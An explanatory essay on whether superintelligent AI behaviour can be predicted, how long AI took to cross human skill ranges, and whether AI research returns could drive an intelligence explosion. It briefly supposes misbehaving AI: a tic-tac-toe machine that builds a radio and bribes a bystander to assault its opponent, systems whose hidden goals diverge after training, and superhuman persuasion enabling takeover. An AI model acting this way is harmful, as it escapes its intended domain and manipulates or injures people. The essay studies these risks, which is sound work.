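Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the puzzle in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The club player knows all the rules of chess but can't work out everything that follows from them, so a surprising move from a stronger player is evidence about the position as well as the player. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same pattern outside chess: as an AI gets smarter, it will be easier to predict that it achieves its goals, even though its exact actions will be harder to predict.

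This kind of prediction depends on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky's other example was of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He couldn't predict a single turn, but he could predict that they would arrive, because he knew where his friend was trying to go and trusted him to find the way. He would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived in another part of the city, though every turn might have been different.

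A reader replied that this was unremarkable. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat adjusts the heating as the weather changes. The reader is right that a system doesn't need to be intelligent to be predictable in this way. He also pointed out that an observer can recognize such a system from outside because its actions vary while the result stays steady. This is one way to learn an unknown goal, although a long record in familiar conditions is weaker evidence of how the same system would use much greater abilities.

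Now suppose that somebody may have secretly paid the champion to lose. He can lose as reliably as he can win, so a spectator can no longer predict the result from his skill alone. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a bribe, she can't be more than about 90% confident that he will win, however large the rating gap is. Similarly, once an AI can achieve almost anything it aims for, most of an observer's uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about the AI's goals. The exceptions are when an equally capable opponent is working against it, or when success depends on something that even a superintelligence couldn't predict.

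People can predict a little about what a superintelligent AI will do without knowing its final goal. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that more resources would help with nearly any goal, so superintelligent agents would by default have a reason to acquire them. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that an engineer who found superconducting cables throughout a well-designed alien machine could guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine is for. But someone who knows only that an AI will try to get more computers doesn't know what it will do with them, which may be what they care about most.

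Knowing a mind's goal isn't enough to predict its methods. The passenger knows that he will reach the airport but not whether his friend will speed past a school. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a regular repeating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It produced the output the researchers had asked for, but the algorithm could never have found this method in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

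### What a smarter agent might think of

An observer may be unable even to list an agent's options. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind, or say precisely what it can and can't do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

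Some domains are so narrow that intelligence brings little advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a person who has learned the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, and that a superintelligence can't play better than perfectly. This is an exception to Yampolskiy's estimate that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, because the result would be predictable however large the gap.

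But the machine that plays tic-tac-toe is also part of the real world. Arbital imagines one that turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. This sounds absurd, although Bird and Layzell's algorithm did make a radio. Anyone relying on a domain being narrow has to make sure the system can't affect anything outside it.

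An AI can be unpredictable without being smarter than people. Even one that is worse than people overall may search through possibilities they find hard to consider, and so come up with something they never expected. Arbital suggests that most stories about surprising AI behaviour are of this kind.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it uses facts people don't know to devise plans they wouldn't recognise as good. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He could understand a plan to bring in cold water from a river, but if he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he wouldn't know the relevant physics.

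He could have learned the physics, though, because people in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today. The example involves a gap in knowledge and doesn't support Urban's claim that explanations would fail. Yampolskiy makes a weaker claim. According to *impossibility theorems in ai*, a list of such results, he holds that for certain decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. But people rarely get complete explanations of each other's decisions, and a simplified one may still show them whether a plan is dangerous.

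The case for strong uncontainability is better in domains that people understand poorly. Yampolskiy quotes arguments for and against it. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past ways of exploiting it have often come as a surprise, so it is hard to say what a superintelligence couldn't persuade someone to do. Chemistry is much better understood, so people can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because such travel would have made it easier for them to reach Earth.

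### Approving a successor

Arbital uses the name Vinge's Principle for the claim that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. It follows that anyone who builds a smarter system, whether a human developer or an AI designing its own successor, has to approve the design without knowing everything the system will do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if the first AI could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. A successor that was merely faster would be an exception, since the first AI could reach the same decisions given more time.

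The designer can still reason about the system in general terms. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts numbers in order without knowing which lists people will give it. Soares and Fallenstein think that present methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They think an AI general running a whole war would be a very different problem, because it would have much more freedom to invent unexpected strategies. "Running the war well" is also much harder to define than "in order".

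An AI that insisted on proof that its successor's reasoning was sound would face another difficulty. If the successor reasoned in a similar way, the AI might try to prove that its own reasoning was sound. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI using such a system can't prove that its own rules, or a successor's identical rules, never lead to a contradiction. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

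Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle and report partial solutions to it. They accept that practical systems would have to rely on probabilities, but note that many of the same problems reappear in early theories of probabilistic logic. Developers today approve models without formally proving them safe. They test a sample of a model's behaviour, which gives good evidence about situations like those tested and weaker evidence about others.

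### Whether its thinking would be alien

Urban asked readers to imagine making a spider far more intelligent than any person. He saw no reason why it would develop empathy or a sense of humour, since its core workings would still be a spider's. He thought an AI would be stranger still, because it isn't biological. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, seems human only because people designed it to, and he expected a superintelligent Siri to quickly lose its human qualities. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that AI systems don't share the evolutionary history that gave people both a lust for power and a sense of fairness and compassion.

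Urban did assume that people would know what goal they had programmed into the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in their book, because developers don't write a model's goals by hand, just as they don't write its methods. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and systems with different goals could behave the same way during training but differently later. Similarly, evolution favoured human ancestors who left many descendants, but humans later invented contraception.

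People who expect alien minds also point to how many kinds of mind are possible, which means an alien one could exist but is weak evidence about which kind training is likely to produce. Human brains all follow roughly the same plan, while artificial minds could follow countless others, so a mind picked at random from all the possible ones would probably be very unlike a human mind. But training doesn't pick minds at random. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet language models mostly write sentences because developers trained them on sentences.

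There are two main reasons to expect a superintelligence's thinking to be somewhat familiar. To predict human writing well, a language model has to capture a lot of what people know, how they argue and what they want. A superintelligence would also face many of the same problems as people, and some problems have only a few good solutions. Octopuses and humans, for example, separately evolved eyes with lenses because both needed to focus light. An AI that designed a bridge would have to deal with the same forces as a human engineer, who could probably follow at least some of its reasoning.

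Neither reason is conclusive. A model can produce human-sounding text without using human methods, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being one. When models train on their own attempts at problems, a strange method that succeeds earns the same reward as a familiar one. To outperform every human expert, a system would also have to go beyond what is in human writing. Shared solutions have limits too. Octopuses, for example, have eyes much like ours, but about two-thirds of their neurons are in their arms.

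Whether people can predict a superhuman AI may therefore depend on the system, and on which part of its thinking they are trying to predict. They could find its arithmetic and engineering easy to follow but not understand how it plans or why it prefers one result to another. Experiments on game programs and language models can show how far this is true of present systems, but not how a much more capable successor would think, especially if it could merge with copies of itself, as Vinge imagined. Vinge also doubted that a mind that kept growing for long enough would feel much kinship with the mind it started as, so people who understood a system well at first might have to keep checking whether they still did.

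Partial familiarity could also mislead people. Urban warned that people would be more tempted to attribute human motives to AI as it became better at seeming human. If they got its goals wrong, its great ability would make them very confident that it would achieve something it wasn't aiming for.

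## How long AI stays near human level, and how much room lies above it

A chess champion and a person who can barely play have nearly identical brains. On Yudkowsky's scale, the village idiot is next to Einstein, so AI should pass through the human range quickly. According to the forum question *[Discussion] How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the wider the range, the more time people will have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival.

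Records show how long AI took to get from beginner to champion level in a few skills, but nobody can measure this range for intelligence in general.

### From beginner to champion

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, starts with a 1957 program whose Elo rating was about 800, the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but that didn't make it the stronger player overall. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, slightly above the highest rating any person has achieved. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range.

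Chess programs spent many years between the level of the average player, whose rating is about 1,500, and that of the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best programs for personal computers, which had reached a rating of 1,631 by 1984 but didn't pass the top human players until 2005.

Programs kept improving after that, and the best one was rated 3,558 by July 2020. The average gain was about 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 afterwards. The early ratings are rough, and recent ones come mostly from games between computers, but progress doesn't seem to have stalled or sped up sharply at the human level. There was no particular reason for it to speed up, since a chess program doesn't help to write the next one.

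Go programs improved much faster near the top of the human range. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), they took more than 30 years to go from being better than human beginners, which they were by 1987, to matching the best players in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In January 2017, a later version played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all.

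*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates the 2015 version of AlphaGo at 3,144 on an Elo scale and AlphaGo Zero, the strongest version of 2017, at 5,185. The program gained about 2,000 points in two years, nearly as much as chess programs gained in 49 years.

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used these guesses to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search program's choices and the results of games it had played against itself, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0, as Silver and Hassabis report in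 *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

This differs from an intelligence explosion because the program improved only its play, while DeepMind's researchers improved the method by which it learned. In their tests, a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Training took the program across the human range in Go in 36 hours, which can look sudden to people who see only the finished program. Counting the research, AI took 30 years to cross that range, which is a better guide to how hard it was to find the method.

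The time AI took to cross the human range varies a lot across other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for draughts (checkers). Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, finds that programs took about two decades to reach a high professional level in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. The fastest crossing was in identifying what a photograph shows, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

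| Task | Human beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The three-year figure for ImageNet probably understates the human range, because hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories. "Top human level" here means the better of two people who had trained for a study. In StarCraft, the comparison depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

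AI can also take a long time to make a small improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers programs that diagnose this eye disease from photographs. The programs started just below the level of human experts and took around ten years to reach it.

### Why similar brains don't make the range narrow

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will move quickly from low human ability to genius. Grace's analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely move. Repairing a slow one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, but someone who has just built their first car, which also barely moves, is about two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Likewise, a person of low ability may have the same brain design as a genius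 but more harmful mutations, whereas an AI developer has no such design to repair. Grace adds that dead people's brains closely resemble those of the living, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people years ago.

People's results also differ more than their brains do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But such differences may come from training or luck as well as ability, and they don't show how hard it is to build a machine that matches the best people. The histories of AI are better evidence because they record how long it took to build such machines.

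AI Impacts' examples are fairly strong evidence against a human range so narrow that AI would cross it in days, at least for single skills and when human engineers are improving the AI. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that self-improving AI could cross the range much faster. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect self-improving AI to do this, so examples from decades of work by people can't refute them.

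### Faster rises in 2025 and 2026

AI scores on some hard tests have recently risen within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the player has to work out what to do, and humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

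Those scores also depend on the software used to run the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats the lower score, from its standard software, as the fair comparison with other models.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The news outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43. The two scores therefore aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

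AI has also passed experts at persuasion, a skill that depends on other people's reactions. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Of these three results, the persuasion study is the most informative about how much room lies above human level. Humans can solve everything in ARC-AGI-3, so a perfect score would show only that AI had caught up. On FrontierMath, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. A system ten times better at mathematics would now get almost the same score. A canvasser can always raise more money, so a donation experiment can measure how far AI is ahead of people. But this one doesn't show how long AI took to gain its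 lead or how much further it could go.

These rises also don't show how fast AI would improve by its own efforts. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an informal test of one leading chess program, attributes 30–50% of the progress to more compute and the rest to better algorithms, both of which people supplied. The companies behind recent language models have also greatly increased their compute and staff. AI now does some of the engineering too, so the recent cases are harder to interpret than the chess record.

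Astra also shows how uneven a single system's abilities can be. In the same month, it scored near the maximum on mathematics that few people could attempt and, with standard software, fell well short on puzzles that humans can solve. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence sometimes assume that all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. Astra has no obvious place on such a scale, and the time AI takes to cross the human range may differ for every skill. AI research is the skill that matters first for the growth claim.

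### How far beyond experts AI could go

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) uses research on human experts to consider how far AI could exceed human ability. Experts usually decide what to do without comparing every option. For example, an experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows how to respond. In an unfamiliar situation, he mentally simulates what would happen, such as where a rescue harness would press on someone, before he acts. Expertise therefore requires knowing many patterns and being able to combine them in a simulation.

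People's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, according to research that Sotala cites. One professor used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only two variables and relied mostly on their political views. An AI with more working memory might handle thousands of variables, and it could research several parts of a question at once while sharing what it found.

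Even a modest improvement might help a lot. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted world events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted them 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks the best participants probably didn't consider vastly more factors, because they had many questions to answer and at least some spent only a few hours a day on them. If so, an AI wouldn't need an astronomically larger simulation to forecast better than people.

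Sotala also argues that human biology limits intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons send signals slowly. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the point where these constraints stopped evolution. They don't seem to run out within the human range. In a long study of gifted young people, 3.8% of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of those in the highest quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% did. Ambition and opportunity may explain some of the difference, and the study can't tell us about intelligence beyond that of the best humans, but there is no sign that the benefits stop just below the top of the human range.

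How quickly AI could get there depends partly on how it gets feedback. Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, so they improve with experience. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and many improve little. A common objection to a fast takeoff is that AI would also have to wait for the world to respond. Sotala replied that it could often learn from records instead, as chess players do when they guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. He expected AI to learn about social behaviour from the huge amount of online conversation. The persuasion study fits that expectation, since language models learn largely from written text.

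Records don't cover everything, and Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. He also suggests that AI might learn from less data than people need, but language models have so far been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible because he found no practical minimum for how long AI would need to become superhuman. This is weak support for such a short timescale, since it means only that research on expertise doesn't rule it out.

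### What no intellect could predict

Some tasks have little room above human level because they are too hard for anyone. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to show that this is true of some predictions. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year.

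Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and ruin it after ten. Forecasters who halve their initial error gain only two more days, and those who measure a thousand times as precisely gain about 20. To forecast a year ahead, they would have to measure roughly 10⁵³ times as precisely as they do now. More intelligence doesn't help much, because the missing information is about the present state of the atmosphere. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone can measure.

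A superintelligence could still predict averages. We can expect July to be warmer than January in London, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. In some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, without recovering most of the lost information.

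They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some circumstances, but it is still unclear how much this affects a whole brain. If it does, even a superintelligence might find it hard to control one person precisely for long.

History may have a similar limit. Tetlock found that experts could predict political events reasonably well up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A fictional mastermind who plans for every contingency decades ahead is therefore unrealistic at any level of intelligence.

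But AI doesn't need such a plan to become very powerful. A poker player can win steadily over a year without being able to predict the next card. A chess player can respond better than the opponent as the game develops without working out the whole game from the first move. Sotala expects a superintelligence to have this kind of advantage, adapting to new situations faster than people can. An AI trying to persuade voters or raise money also needs to be right only on average, and chaos in individual brains doesn't prevent that. Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks still leave ample room for AI to outperform people. These probably include mathematics and programming, the skills most useful for building better AI.

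The limits rule out a literal reading of "better at everything". They matter to the growth claim only if something essential to AI research leaves little room for improvement, and the limits on long-range weather forecasting aren't a good reason to expect that.

### A test without a top mark

Researchers could settle much of the dispute with tasks that have no maximum score and that people of every level, including the best in the world, have attempted. They would record when AI matched a typical professional, when it beat the best one, and when its lead over the best was as large as the best person's lead over the typical one. Intervals of a few months in many unrelated skills would support the view that human ability spans a narrow band, while intervals of many years, as in chess, would count against it.

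AI research is the most important skill to test in this way, because the growth claim depends on it most. Human teams and AI systems could get the same compute and time to improve a training method, and be scored on the size of the improvement. The organisers would have to repeat the contest with successive models and record the compute and human work that went into each, because a rapid crossing of the human range that needed ten times the investment would be weak evidence of what AI could do alone. If later models kept improving at most other skills but levelled off at AI research slightly above the best human team, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling on AI research ability.

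## Whether research gains outrun diminishing returns and shortages of compute

AI may improve slowly even if it has plenty of room to get better at AI research, because each discovery takes more work than the last. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1. Most central estimates from recent attempts to measure *r* and related quantities are so close to 1 that a reasonable change in the data or assumptions reverses the conclusion about whether progress would speed up.

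### Estimates from past research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards). They compared growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort, measured by the number of people who had published papers in each field.

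Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89, is for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

The weakest assumption is that these gains came from researchers' work. Chan and colleagues point out that companies were rapidly adding compute over the same years, and that some inventions bring large gains only at large scale. With little compute, for example, the transformer's gains are fairly small. With fixed hardware, *r* would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*. Counting authors could bias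 the estimates in either direction, depending on how broadly a field is defined. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions in this debate as "shakier than most people realize".

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to forecast that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They averaged the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the growth equation. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

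A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 37 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The forecast also assumes that *r* holds steady while efficiency rises about 360-fold, and that compute and data never run short.

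The tenfold figure refers to software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional compute. On that assumption, if software progress became ten times faster and compute stopped growing, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast as it does now.

### Why AI has to become both more capable and more efficient

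The usual growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough beginners can replace any expert. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Tadepalli holds the human staff and the hardware fixed.

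If AI can do 90% of the tasks and research needs every task in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour makes research only ten times as fast, as in the 100-day project. If a laboratory can partly make up for too little work on one task by doing more of another, the limit is higher, at about 370 times as fast with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes. In both cases, greater efficiency eventually stops helping unless AI also takes over more of the tasks that humans still do.

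Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough hardware to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. Its workforce can't exceed the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, however many new tasks AI learns, because each new task takes compute away from the others. A workforce of fixed size makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find. Greater efficiency would let the same hardware run more automated researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

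Each requirement therefore has its own return. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling set by the tasks that people still do. In the long run, the lower return determines whether progress accelerates, so both must be above 1.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Half the weight went to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The combined estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a return of 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Published estimates of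 similar returns include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and credited 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then used the times people took on METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and the capability return is 3.45.

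Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations in which the inputs varied across the published evidence.

| | Baseline estimate | Median in simulations | 95% interval in simulations | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, AI became capable of enough tasks but not efficient enough. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the evidence. The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, because the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, and that comparison doesn't depend on exactly where either return falls relative to 1.

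The capability figure rests on little evidence, though it appears to leave a comfortable margin. Tadepalli estimated how common long tasks are from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. Nobody has measured how well one research task can substitute for another, so Tadepalli borrowed a value from models of the wider economy. With both inputs at the low end of their ranges, the capability return falls to about 0.5.

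The efficiency figure depends heavily on which evidence one trusts. The price data alone would give a return of about 1.4, while another source, which counts only improvements that help at any scale, would give about 0.1.

Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could make an explosion harder or easier. It omits the need for compute to run experiments, which could make an explosion harder. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, and it treats AI with better judgement than the best researchers as merely more efficient.

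### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in a model helps its developers build the next one. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points in Epoch AI's data, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They also assume that efficiency and total research effort have been tripling every year.

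On these figures, keeping progress steady while the index rises by one point requires about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than that, progress accelerates without more people or hardware.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

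The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only part of research. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

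The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Chan and colleagues assume, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold rate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their own rough estimate of the gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

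### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

The number of automated researchers could grow while the compute for testing their ideas stayed the same. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly can't. More researchers could design better experiments and waste fewer, which would make research labour a substitute for compute. But if the only way to test an idea is to run a huge experiment, labour and compute are complements.

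Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and staff are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

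Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 if research needs a certain amount of compute, whatever the size of the experiments. Labour can then largely replace compute, and whether there is an explosion depends on *r*. If research instead needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, their estimate from the same data is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. With an elasticity near 0, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced, so that even a fixed human staff could produce one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

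The same data can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, and a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If we count raw compute, the price has fallen and the laboratory buys far more, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for labor. If we count full-size experiments, the price of each has risen 100-fold relative to wages and the laboratory still spends a growing share of its budget on them, which suggests that it can't do without them.

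Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption is about how much compute went into research. They relied on one news report, which said that OpenAI's research used a third as much compute as its training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, which is one of the inputs they were trying to study. The exact ratio matters little if it stayed constant. If it changed a lot, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say the result for full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

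Even if labour and compute are complements, research could speed up a great deal before compute limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if the elasticity of substitution between them were about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about 12 days. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.5, and labour and compute started with equal weight, the same formula would give only a doubling of speed.

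A reader of Davidson's post argued that the ratio of labour to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a convincing objection to a model that uses raw compute, but a less convincing one to a model that uses near-full-size experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on how large the experiments have to be.

Chan and colleagues note that small experiments already help predict some large-scale results. But Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from everything else.

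This could mean that software progress would stall soon after compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding their compute and had little reason to look for any other kind. Automated researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on larger scale.

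They might also learn to predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, so that a laboratory could run 1,000 tests with the compute it now uses for one. That would be a very large one-time gain. If the largest models kept growing, the tests would have to keep shrinking relative to them for compute to stop being a constraint. More efficient algorithms don't solve this on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for the tests and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

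### Data, human tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead. Much of AI research is similar, since a system can change a training method and measure whether the new model is better. Progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to keep AI's gains in AI research from spreading to other fields than to stop the gains themselves.

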